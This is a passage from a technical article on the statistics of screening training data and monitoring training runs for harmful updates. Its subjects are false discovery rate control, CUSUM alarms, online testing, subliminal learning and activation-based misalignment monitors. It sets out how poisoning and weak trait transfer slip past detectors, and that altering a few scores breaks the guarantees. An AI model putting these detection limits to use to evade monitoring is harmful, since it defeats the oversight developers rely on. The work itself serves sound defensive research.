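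The limits come from an estimate of the number of false alarms. Benign p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of t flags at most about mt benign updates on average. Dividing mt by the number of flags estimates the share that are wrong. At a cutoff of 0.05, the estimate is 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. At 0.1, it is 1 out of 6, or 17%. The procedure uses the loosest cutoff at which the estimate is no higher than q. This cutoff becomes looser as the number of high-scoring harmful updates increases.

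This estimate uses the same data twice, to choose the cutoff and to judge it, so it needs a proof. Ferreira and Zwinderman give a short one for independent p-values, which goes roughly as follows. Take one benign update, replace its p-value with zero, run the procedure and call the number of flags r. This number depends only on the other updates. With the real p-value back in place, the procedure flags this update exactly when that p-value is at most rq/m, and the number of flags is then still r. For a benign update, the probability of this is rq/m. One false alarm among r flags adds 1/r to the share that are wrong, so on average the update adds

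(rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m

The r cancels, so it doesn't matter how many flags there are or how the harmful updates score. Adding up over all m₀ benign updates gives

false discovery rate = q × m₀/m

which is never more than q. If the whole dataset is benign, every flag is wrong, so the false discovery rate is simply the chance of flagging anything. With q at 10%, the procedure flags nothing in nine out of ten clean datasets, whereas the fixed 1% rate in the first table raises about 100 false alarms in each.

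The guarantee applies to the average share of wrong flags over many datasets. Ferreira and Zwinderman show that the share in a single dataset settles near this average when there are many flags. In a list of only four flags, one mistake makes the share 25%.

### Scores that depend on one another

Conformal p-values, which rank each new score among the clean ones, are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains too few high scores, every p-value comes out too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that the correlation between two benign p-values is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 with 999 clean scores. Even a correlation this small can make some methods unreliable. Fisher's combination test, for example, multiplies p-values together to test whether a dataset contains any outliers. With three times as many candidates as clean scores, a version designed for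 a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% in large samples.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works under this dependence. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that its guarantee holds for a kind of positive dependence in which a larger p-value for any benign update means the other p-values are more likely to be large too. Roughly, this is harmless because a benign update with a small p-value tends to appear in a long list of flags, where one false flag is a smaller fraction of the total.

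Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this property. In the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the proof adds one benign candidate to the clean set. Its rank in this pool is random and independent of how the other candidates compare with the pool. Removing it lowers the p-value of every candidate that scored no higher than it did. A higher score means a smaller p-value for the removed candidate and lower p-values for more of the others, so small p-values tend to occur together. As in section 5, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

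The theorem also requires benign candidates to be independent of each other, and training data often violates this. Fifty refusals written from one template have nearly the same gradient, so they score high or low together. With exact copies, the false discovery rate stays at or below its target because their dependence is perfectly positive, but the number of false flags varies widely between datasets. Suppose a benign dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 exact copies of each of 200 templates, and that clean scores are plentiful. With q at 10%, the procedure flags nothing in 90% of such datasets and at least 50 benign examples in the other 10%. The theorem gives no guarantee for near-copies, whose scores differ slightly.

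Other common practices can create dependence of the wrong kind. If a developer subtracts each batch's average gradient before scoring, the scores become negatively dependent, because a high score for one example lowers the others in its batch. Scores from successive training steps under Adam are also related, because the steps share momentum.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 paper also gives a correction that works under any dependence, provided each p-value is valid on its own. The developer runs the same procedure with q divided by

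1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For the ten p-values above, this sum is 2.93, and the procedure flags three updates instead of five. For 10,000 updates, the sum is 9.79, so a 10% target becomes about 1%. Removing near-duplicates before screening usually loses fewer detections. Drawing the clean set at random from the same stream as the candidates, duplicates included, also helps. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) contains a theorem that allows dependence as long as the scores of clean updates and benign candidates are interchangeable, even once the harmful scores are known.

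None of these guarantees covers deliberate tampering. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that altering very few scores, sometimes only one, can push the false discovery rate well above its target. The effect is smaller when the procedure flags many items, so the guarantee is easiest to break when harmful updates are rare.

### How many clean scores the procedure needs

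With 999 clean scores, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/1,000. For 10,000 candidates and a target of 10%, the limit for the kth smallest p-value is k × 0.00001, which reaches 0.001 only at k = 100. The procedure therefore flags nothing if only a few candidates stand out, however high they score. It flags candidates only if at least 100 outscore every clean example, or at least 200 outscore all but the highest one, or at least 300 outscore all but the highest two, and so on.

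Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 candidates are harmful and the detector is perfect, so all 50 score above every benign update. About ten benign candidates will also score above the whole clean set by chance. The total of about 60 is usually too few, and the procedure flags nothing in about 99% of such datasets. With 100 harmful candidates, it would flag all of them plus about ten benign ones.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for the number of clean scores:

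n ≈ m / (q × k)

Here k is the number of harmful updates that the procedure could detect if it knew the benign distribution exactly. Mary and Roquain derived the rule only up to a constant factor, but in their simulations it held without any adjustment. With q at 10%, it gives these figures:

| Candidates | Detectable harmful updates | Clean scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
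| 1,000,000 | 250 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The third row corresponds to the 250 poisoned documents from section 4, optimistically assuming that all are detectable. A better procedure would not remove the problem. Mary and Roquain prove that when there are fewer clean scores than candidates, no method that uses only those two sets of scores can both control the false discovery rate and match, for every distribution of scores, the detection rate of a developer who knows the benign distribution.

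They applied the method to a search for faint galaxies, with 3.3 million candidate bright spots. The astronomers took a null sample of about the same size from the same images by reversing the sign of the dark spots. A gradient detector could likewise get a null sample by reversing the sign of strongly negative alignment scores, but only if benign scores are symmetrical around zero. A shared answer format can shift benign scores upwards (section 5), which would make the method raise too many false alarms.

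Screening each source separately can reduce the number of clean scores needed. In a file of 1,000 examples, the procedure needs only ten to score above all 999 clean scores in order to flag them. This helps if the harmful examples are concentrated in one file. However, the 10% target then applies to each file rather than to the combined list, so a developer who screens 100 clean files should expect false alarms in up to about ten of them.

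### Error control cannot supply missing separation

Even with unlimited clean data, a weak detector catches almost no harmful updates at a low false discovery rate. At a 1% base rate, benign updates outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. For 90% of flags to be correct, the true-positive rate must be 9 × 99 = 891 times the false-positive rate. The equal-variance model gives the threshold that achieves the required ratio, and the table shows the share of harmful updates above that threshold for several base rates.

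| d′ | AUC | 0.1% harmful | 1% harmful | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.865 | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 4.4% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 11% | 36% | 74% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 57% | 81% | 96% | 99.7% |

The first row uses the best result from the insecure-code experiment. On a test set that is half harmful, like the one in that experiment, such a detector would find nearly half of the harmful examples with only one flag in ten wrong. In a dataset of a million examples with 10,000 harmful ones, it would find about four at the same proportion of wrong flags. The threshold for the larger dataset has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2.2 million, so setting it from clean data would take more than two million clean scores. A detector with a d′ of 4 would need just over a thousand.

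Even if the developer relaxes the target and accepts that half of the flags will be wrong, a detector with a d′ of 1.56 catches only 3.2% of harmful updates at a 1% base rate. As in section 3, a real detector could do much better than the equal-variance model predicts if its harmful scores are more spread out than its benign ones.

Geneticists have the same difficulty. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, analyses data on 6,033 genes from 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Efron estimates that about 422 genes differ between the groups, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% reports only 60. Most of the differing genes it misses have scores at which unaffected genes are more common than affected ones. Efron adds that repeating the study would probably produce a list of similar length that barely overlapped with the first. A short list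 of flagged training examples may be equally unstable, so a developer shouldn't assume the unflagged examples are harmless.

### Storey's estimate of the benign share

The procedure's false discovery rate is q × m₀/m, so the procedure is stricter than necessary when much of the data is harmful. If half of the updates are harmful, a target of 10% yields an actual rate of 5%. A developer who knew the benign share, m₀/m, could divide q by it and flag more updates.

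Storey's estimate gets the benign share from the large p-values. Harmful updates seldom have p-values above, say, 0.5, while half of the benign ones do. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives roughly the number of benign updates. For a general cutoff λ, the estimate is

benign share ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

Two of the ten p-values in the example are above 0.5, so the estimate is 3/5, or 0.6. Dividing 0.1 by 0.6 raises q to 0.167 and the sixth limit to 0.10, so the procedure now also flags the update with a p-value of 0.08. According to *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023), Schweder and Spjøtvoll proposed the estimator in 1982, and it got its name from John Storey's 2002 paper. Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for this version of the procedure with conformal p-values, though it can fail with other positively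 dependent p-values.

The correction has almost no effect when harm is rare. At a 1% base rate, it raises q from 10% to about 10.1%. It might be more useful for estimating the base rate, which developers seldom know, but it is too imprecise to measure low base rates. With 10,000 candidates and 999 clean scores, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, mostly because the clean set is small. That is precise enough to distinguish a clean dataset from one that is 20% harmful, but not from one that is 1% harmful. The estimate also counts every difference between the clean set and the candidates as harm, even a difference in format.

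### The local false discovery rate and the cost rule

The false discovery rate is an average over the whole list of flags, and the flags nearest the threshold are worse than that average. Efron's local false discovery rate describes a single score instead. It is the chance that an update with score x is benign:

local false discovery rate = (1 − π) b(x) / ((1 − π) b(x) + π h(x))

As before, π is the base rate, and b(x) and h(x) are the heights of the benign and harmful score distributions at x.

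This is 1 minus the probability that the update is harmful, so the cost rule from section 4 is really a limit on the local false discovery rate. It tells the developer to flag an update when the local rate is below

cost of a miss / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, use the same rule to criticise the usual practice of controlling only the average. In some of their simulations, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the false discovery rate at 5% while the last item on the list was a mistake more than 30% of the time. They also point out that setting the target rate at one's break-even point achieves nothing. If one false alarm cancels out the benefit of nine correct flags, a list with a 10% false discovery rate has no net benefit.

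The next table applies this to gradient detectors with a 1% base rate and a 10% false discovery rate, again under the equal-variance model. The last column gives the false-alarm penalty at which the threshold would be best.

| d′ | Chance that a flag at the threshold is wrong | Implied cost of a false alarm, in misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 14% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 28% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.9 |

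For the weak detector, a 10% target for the false discovery rate makes sense only if wrongly flagging a benign example is about six times as bad as missing a harmful one. Few developers who screen for dangerous data would weigh the two errors that way. In section 4, a developer who considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm did best with a precision of 17%, or a false discovery rate of 83%. A low false discovery rate suits cases where each flag has a serious consequence, such as taking up a scarce expert's time or accusing a customer. The cost rule is the better guide for deleting examples from a large dataset.

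Soloff and colleagues also propose a procedure that controls the chance that the last flag, the one with the largest p-value, is wrong. It flags the k updates with the smallest p-values, choosing k to minimize the kth smallest p-value minus kℓ/m, where ℓ is the target for that chance. If no k gives a negative value, it flags nothing. With ℓ at 0.1, it flags four of the ten updates in the example, one fewer than Benjamini-Hochberg. Their proof assumes independent p-values, so it does not directly cover conformal p-values that share a calibration set.

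A histogram is enough for a rough estimate of the local rate. In the prostate study, 17 genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where Efron expected 2.68 unaffected genes, so the local rate is about 2.68/17, or 16%. A developer could do the same by counting the candidates in a narrow range of alignment scores and using the clean set to predict how many benign ones to expect in that range.

Efron reports genes with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less and admits that this cutoff is subjective. Meeting it takes strong evidence when harm is rare. If 1% of updates are harmful, a score must be at least 396 times as likely among harmful updates as among benign ones, compared with 36 times if 10% are harmful.

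The local rate can also account for an example's source. Suppose that 10% of a dataset is harmful and an example's score gives it a 40% chance of being benign. If the example comes from a source where half of the data is harmful, Efron's formula lowers that chance to 6.9%. *Rejoinder* (Efron, 2008), a reply to commentators, suggests choosing the list by the ordinary false discovery rate and grading the items on it by the local one.

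### Auditing training data

The gradient detectors in the earlier sections don't use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to set their thresholds. The closest application is an auditing framework that Niu and colleagues published in November 2026. It tests whether a document was part of a model's training data, for example when a publisher suspects that a company used its books. The scores come from the probabilities that the model gives to the document's words, not from gradients. The framework otherwise follows the same pattern. It scores held-out documents that the model never trained on, turns each new document's score into a conformal p-value, and applies the procedure at 10%.

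They tested it on repeated samples of 30, 50 or 100 documents, with training documents making up between 10% and 100% of each sample.

| Documents | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Training documents found when they are half of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.755 | 15.6% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text | 0.848 | 15.2% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | 0.970 | 53.5% | about 75% |

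The average share of wrong flags stayed below 10% in all of the main tests. Detection depended on how well the scores separated the two groups, as the power calculation would suggest. For the scientific papers, the procedure found only about 11–13% of the training documents, even when the sample contained nothing else. Training documents made up between 10% and 100% of these samples, so even the hardest was easier than a search for rare harmful updates.

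A second test checked only whether a sample as a whole differed from the held-out documents. When half of the scientific papers came from the training data, it gave a positive result for about 75% of samples of 30 papers and 100% of samples of 100. Weak scores can therefore show that a collection contains something unusual, even when they can't show which items are responsible. For a gradient detector, this might justify rejecting a file or running a safety test on a model trained with it. But the test responds to any difference in the scores, including one caused by a harmless change of topic or format.

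Niu and colleagues also varied the calibration set for the medical data. When it contained too many long answers, the procedure flagged more documents, and the false discovery rate rose above 10% in samples where only 10% of the documents came from the training data. They prove that a mismatch between the clean and candidate scores adds at most δ to the false discovery rate, where δ measures the distance between the actual joint distribution of all the scores and an ideal one. But a small mismatch repeated over thousands of scores can bring δ close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. Matching the calibration set to the data, or calibrating within groups, protects better.

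### Testing claims about a model's behaviour

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) presents DISCO, a method for controlling errors when testing claims about how a finished model behaves, such as whether it writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. One language model proposes claims about another model, which may generate text or images. The tests do not identify which training data caused a behaviour.

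Without statistical testing, this kind of search is unreliable. Madras and colleagues tested five existing strategies in which a language model decides for itself what counts as a discovery, then tried to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. They estimated that between 40% and nearly 100% of the findings were false, depending on the strategy.

Claims about behaviour overlap, and each result influences which claim the search tries next, so Madras and colleagues needed a method that tolerates any dependence. They use e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that there is no effect. If there really is none, the expected amount at the end is at most 1, so a large amount is evidence of an effect. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for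 which

k × (kth largest e-value) / m ≥ 1/q

It then accepts the k claims with the largest e-values. Adding this step to the existing strategies brought their false discovery rates down to around the 10% target but removed 36% of their true discoveries on average.

One reason for the loss is that the developer has to fix m in advance at the largest number of claims the search could test, whereas DISCO uses the number it actually tested. To keep the guarantee, DISCO stops testing a claim once the claim's e-value is high enough or the claim has been through a set number of rounds. In its standard form, it also shows the searching model only a coarse grade for each claim, not the outputs. At the same 10% target, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a guarantee.

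E-values would also protect a gradient detector against near-duplicates and other dependence between examples, but they lose much of their power to flag examples if the developer starts from conformal p-values. Madras and colleagues convert a p-value p into the e-value κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With 999 clean scores, the largest possible e-value for any κ is about 53. For 10,000 candidates and a 10% target, about 1,900 of them would have to outscore every clean example before the procedure flagged anything. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction needs about 980, and the ordinary procedure needs 100.

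## Raising alarms while training is under way

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from section 7 needs every p-value before it can flag anything. A developer watching a live training run has to decide about each step before any later scores exist. Rerunning the procedure as scores arrive doesn't solve this, because it can keep changing past decisions (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022, *Online multiple hypothesis testing*). Changing a decision about step 300 at step 900 would mean repeating 600 steps of training.

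The simplest alternative is a fixed threshold for every step, but false alarms add up. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a benign run of 2,000 steps produces about 20 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run to 5%, the Bonferroni correction (section 7) lowers the rate per step to 0.0025%. If benign scores are normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations above the benign mean, and a detector with a d′ of 1.56 would then catch only 0.6% of harmful steps. Setting the threshold from clean data also takes about 40,000 steps.

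The strict threshold still works against a single strongly harmful step, such as one whose batch comes entirely from a poisoned file. If such steps score on average 6 standard deviations above the benign mean, the threshold catches 97% of them. It is nearly useless against a long run of steps that each push the model slightly in a harmful direction.

### Learning a trait from very weak alignment

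Subliminal learning is an example of this second pattern. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it, told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy came to prefer owls too. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured gradient alignment at every step of a much smaller version of the experiment, using a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

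The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. A teacher network learns to read digits using the first ten. A student network starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. Training takes about 295 steps, and the student never trains on a digit. Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of test digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Reading digits, though harmless, stands in here for a bad behaviour. The reference direction is the gradient of the loss on real digits, recalculated at every step.

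The alignment score was positive on 78% of steps, but the mean cosine was only 0.0075. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.0097, and the average step scored 0.78 standard deviations above zero. If benign steps have the same spread around a mean of zero, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 6% of the student's steps, and the strict threshold would catch about one step every six runs.

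Kitkana and Arora tested whether this weak alignment caused the learning by projecting the reference direction out of the student's gradient whenever the dot product was positive. SafeGrad does much the same with conflicting gradients (section 4). The student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, but it still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. By the figures above, the projection shortened a typical gradient by less than 0.01%.

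This result may overstate the role of alignment. The projection removed positive components but left negative ones, so the remaining updates tended to push the student away from reading digits, and its loss on digits did rise. Removing components of both signs would be a cleaner test.

Kitkana and Arora also tried a milder defence, liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from its original outputs. The penalty was at full strength for the first of five passes through the data and then faded to zero. It lowered the alignment in the first pass, but the student learned faster as the penalty faded and still reached 49% accuracy. Such a defence can therefore make an alarm less likely to sound while preventing little of the harm.

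### Adding up weak evidence

Weak alignment becomes easier to detect over many steps. If benign steps score above zero half the time and steps are independent, 50 benign steps give 25 positive scores on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.5. At the rate in the digit experiment, 50 steps give 39 positive scores, about four standard deviations above the benign average. Only about one in 22,000 benign windows of 50 steps would have 39 or more positive scores.

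Averaging the scores works better than using only their signs, because it also uses their sizes. The average of n independent scores has a separation of d′√n, so a separation of 0.78 for one step grows to 5.5 after 50 steps. This is the opposite of batch dilution (section 3), because every score in the average carries some of the signal.

However, neither assumption holds exactly. Benign scores can have a mean above zero, for instance because of a shared format (section 5). If benign steps were positive 60% of the time, the expected count would be 30, and 39 would be only 2.6 standard deviations above it. A test based on a 50% rate would eventually raise an alarm on every such benign run. After 1,000 steps, about 600 scores would be positive, 6.3 standard deviations above the 500 expected at a 50% rate. The digit experiment can't show which rate is realistic, because it had no comparison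 run in which the student learned nothing about digits.

Steps are not independent either, because successive steps start from nearly the same weights and share Adam's momentum. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) traces how the optimiser carries a subliminal signal forward. It reports that random gradients pass through the same later stages, so steps in benign runs should be dependent too.

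In Kitkana and Arora's figures, the share of positive scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points. With 295 independent steps, it would have been 2.4 points, and a figure of 10.2 is roughly what 16 independent steps would give. Real differences between the runs probably explain some of this variation, so the effective number of independent steps is likely to be higher than 16. But even a correlation of 0.5 between the signs of neighbouring steps, halving with each further step of separation, would reduce the four standard deviations to 2.3.

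Accumulation seems to matter in language models as well. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored lists of numbers by how much a biased prompt, such as one about loving owls, raised their probability. They then trained a model on single examples and measured how far each step moved it towards the trait. The correlation between score and movement was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a model on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its model's movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

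That comparison exaggerates the effect of accumulation, since averaging over a group also removes noise between examples. With only ten groups, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. The effects predicted from gradients closely matched the measured ones, so a poor gradient approximation does not explain the weak correlation for single steps. That correlation also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the start may be a poor guide to later steps.

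The optimiser can determine whether gradients weakly aligned with a trait's direction instil that trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a biased teacher's number lists and found a small but consistent component along the trait's direction in the gradients. The models acquired the trait with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similarly low training loss. A few weights had very large gradients that dominated the updates in plain gradient descent, and Adam scales those down. Blank and colleagues report that other researchers did get the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but that they could not reproduce this result themselves. The optimiser's influence is a further reason to score its actual step instead of the raw gradient (section 1).

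### CUSUM

Counting over a fixed window of 50 steps requires guessing how long the harmful stretch will last. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s for industrial quality control. The developer first converts each step's alignment score to z, the number of standard deviations above the benign mean, then updates a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

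An alarm sounds when the running total S exceeds the threshold h. The other setting, k, is subtracted from the total at every step, so the total tends to fall during benign training. The total has a floor of zero because a long benign stretch could otherwise push it so low that later harm would not trigger the alarm.

Developers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. If harmful steps raise the mean of z from 0 to A and the scores are normal, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one step is A × (z − A/2). Scores above A/2 are therefore evidence of harm, and lower scores are evidence against it.

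Here is a trace with k at 0.5 and h at 5, in which the scores shift upwards from step 5.

| Step | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 (alarm) |

None of these scores would exceed a single-step threshold of 2.3. The developer can also use the total to estimate when the harmful updates began. It was last at zero at step 2, so the developer might return to the weights saved there, although in this case that is two steps further back than necessary.

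Developers choose h to give an acceptable average run length, the mean number of benign steps before a false alarm. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) traces this measure to Page and Gary Lorden. For k at 0.5 and h at 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average run length of 465 for a chart that detects shifts in both directions. A chart that detects only upward shifts raises half as many false alarms, so its average run length is about 930. A benign run of 2,000 steps would have about two false alarms.

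Raising h to 8.7 increases the average run length to about 40,000, the same as for the strict single-step threshold. The next table compares the two methods at this setting, using a standard approximation for CUSUM and assuming independent normal scores.

| Shift in mean score, in standard deviations | Average steps to alarm, single-step threshold | Average steps to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
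| 0.5 | 5,300 | 98 |
| 0.78 | 1,900 | 29 |
| 1.56 | 160 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

For a shift like the one in the digit experiment, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about a tenth of the 295 steps, while the single-step threshold would usually raise none during the whole run. The last row assumes that the shift persists. If only one step scores 6, CUSUM adds 5.5 to its total, which may not reach 8.7, and the total then falls back toward zero. Running both alarms covers both lasting shifts and single-step spikes, but it roughly doubles the false alarms unless the developer makes each alarm stricter.

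Data may be harmful from the first step, as when a customer uploads a bad dataset, so the developer can start the total at a positive value instead of zero. The documentation for the statistics program JMP cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier in which this head start has little effect on a process that is running normally.

Dependence between steps makes the real average run length shorter than the calculated one. A safer way to set h is to run the chart on complete benign training runs and use the highest total in each as a calibration score, as in section 5. With 19 benign runs, setting h at the highest of the 19 scores gives a new benign run at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This holds regardless of the mean benign score or how strongly the steps within a run depend on one another, as long as the new run is exchangeable with the other 19. Completing 19 benign runs is practical for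 small fine-tuning jobs but not for training a large model from scratch.

Liu and colleagues limit accumulated change directly. They measure how far the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers have moved towards a trait, and set upper and lower limits based on how much this measure varies at baseline. A penalty in the training loss pushes the model back only when it goes outside these limits. For a Qwen model trained on a malicious teacher's number lists, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without lowering accuracy on the number task. On Llama, the same method lowered accuracy by about four points in the animal-preference experiments.

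Drift towards a trait doesn't always change behaviour, however. Llama models trained on number lists from a teacher model that favoured whales drifted clearly towards that trait, by 4.3 units (standard deviation 0.8 between runs), but they named whales as their favourite animal 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% before training. An alarm on accumulated drift would have stopped these runs for a change in behaviour too small to matter, at least by that test.

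### Online false discovery control

CUSUM tests a single hypothesis throughout the run, that training has started to go wrong. A developer who drops individual batches and continues training tests a new hypothesis at every step, and may care most about what share of the dropped batches were benign. Robertson and colleagues draw the same distinction between sequential testing, where data on one hypothesis accumulates, and online testing, where new hypotheses keep arriving.

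A fixed level for every step doesn't control this share (section 7). The crudest remedy is alpha-spending, an online version of the Bonferroni correction in which the levels for all the tests add up to the target. In a stream with no fixed end, the levels have to shrink towards zero. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) gives an example in which each level is half the one before. With a 10% target, the level for the tenth test is then only about 0.01%.

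Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing, published in 2008, lets the developer regain some of the budget. The developer starts with a small amount of "wealth" and chooses a level α_t for each step, using only past decisions. Each unflagged step reduces the wealth by α_t/(1 − α_t), and each flagged step adds a fixed reward. If the initial wealth and the reward are both 0.05 and the level is 0.001 per step, the initial wealth lasts for 49 steps without a flag, and each flag allows about 50 more. The reward makes sense because each flag lengthens the list of flagged steps, which can then contain more mistakes without exceeding the target share.

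LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari introduced, sets the levels by the times of past discoveries. Each discovery starts a new series of levels that gradually decline. In the later version that Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018) describe in *SAFFRON*, the rule amounts to keeping

(sum of all levels so far) / (number of flags so far) ≤ α

where the number of flags counts as one until there are two. The sum of the levels estimates the number of false alarms from above, much as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does with a single cutoff. With α at 10%, the levels can add up to 0.1 before the second flag and to 1 after ten flags.

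LORD estimates the number of false alarms as if every step were benign, so it is stricter than necessary when many are harmful. Ramdas and colleagues' method, SAFFRON, corrects this in the same way as Storey's estimate (section 7). By default, it adds nothing to the estimate for a step whose p-value is 0.5 or less, and twice the step's test level for any other step. Benign steps therefore still add the right amount on average, while harmful steps usually add nothing. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that SAFFRON can flag more than LORD if a significant fraction of the tested effects are real and the signals are strong. Like Storey's estimate, it hardly helps when harm is rare.

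When harm is rare, all of these methods still need the strict threshold described at the start of this section. If LORD has an initial wealth of 0.05 and no step is flagged, the average level over 2,000 steps is at most 0.0025%. Conformal p-values that small again require about 40,000 clean steps. The budget is more useful when harmful updates are common or arrive in clusters. For example, a company that screens files from many customers could test each file as it arrives, and early detections would allow looser levels for later files.

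The guarantees also depend on how the p-values from different steps are related. Javanmard and Montanari proved control of the false discovery rate for independent p-values, and *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends this to positive dependence between nearby ones. That suits neighbouring training steps better, but conformal p-values that share one calibration set are dependent however far apart the steps are. Dropping a flagged batch also changes the model, and so every later score. Ramdas and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that allows for this, provided that each benign p-value remains valid given the earlier decisions. It limits the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags, which can differ from the false discovery rate when there are few flags.

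### Watching activations at checkpoints

A monitor can also examine the model itself, whose weights contain the sum of all past updates. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this with activations rather than gradients. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how well a gradient alarm would work, but they show what a good alarm during training can achieve.

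The monitor uses a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction is computed before fine-tuning as the difference between the model's average activations under prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that discourage it. Every ten steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral questions through the model and measures how far the model's average activations have moved along the seven directions. A random forest, a predictor built from many decision trees, then estimates the share of the model's answers that would be misaligned. The monitor flags the checkpoint if this estimate exceeds 6%.

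They fitted one predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using runs on four datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. The test covered 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. At 217 of the checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's actual answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with simpler ones.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
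|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The direction of the change adds information beyond its size, and the choice of which directions to monitor also matters. With seven random directions, the monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

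The two error rates in the first row come from only four misses and five false positives. Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, so 98% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, the same error rates would give a precision of

(0.01 × 0.982) / (0.01 × 0.982 + 0.99 × 0.020) ≈ 33%

so two out of three flags would be false alarms. This figure is sensitive to the type of predictor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, which would give a precision of about 8%. Cross-validation on the calibration data had hardly distinguished between the two, so a developer could easily have chosen the worse one.

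All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. None came from the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those runs all used one dataset of number sequences, which barely moved the models' activations. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate per run could also be as high as 22%. In a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers also moved some models' activations a long way, yet the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints while missing 6.2% of dangerous ones. These error rates apply to models and training methods like those used for calibration, and the monitor may need recalibrating for other settings (section 9).

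### How early the alarm sounds

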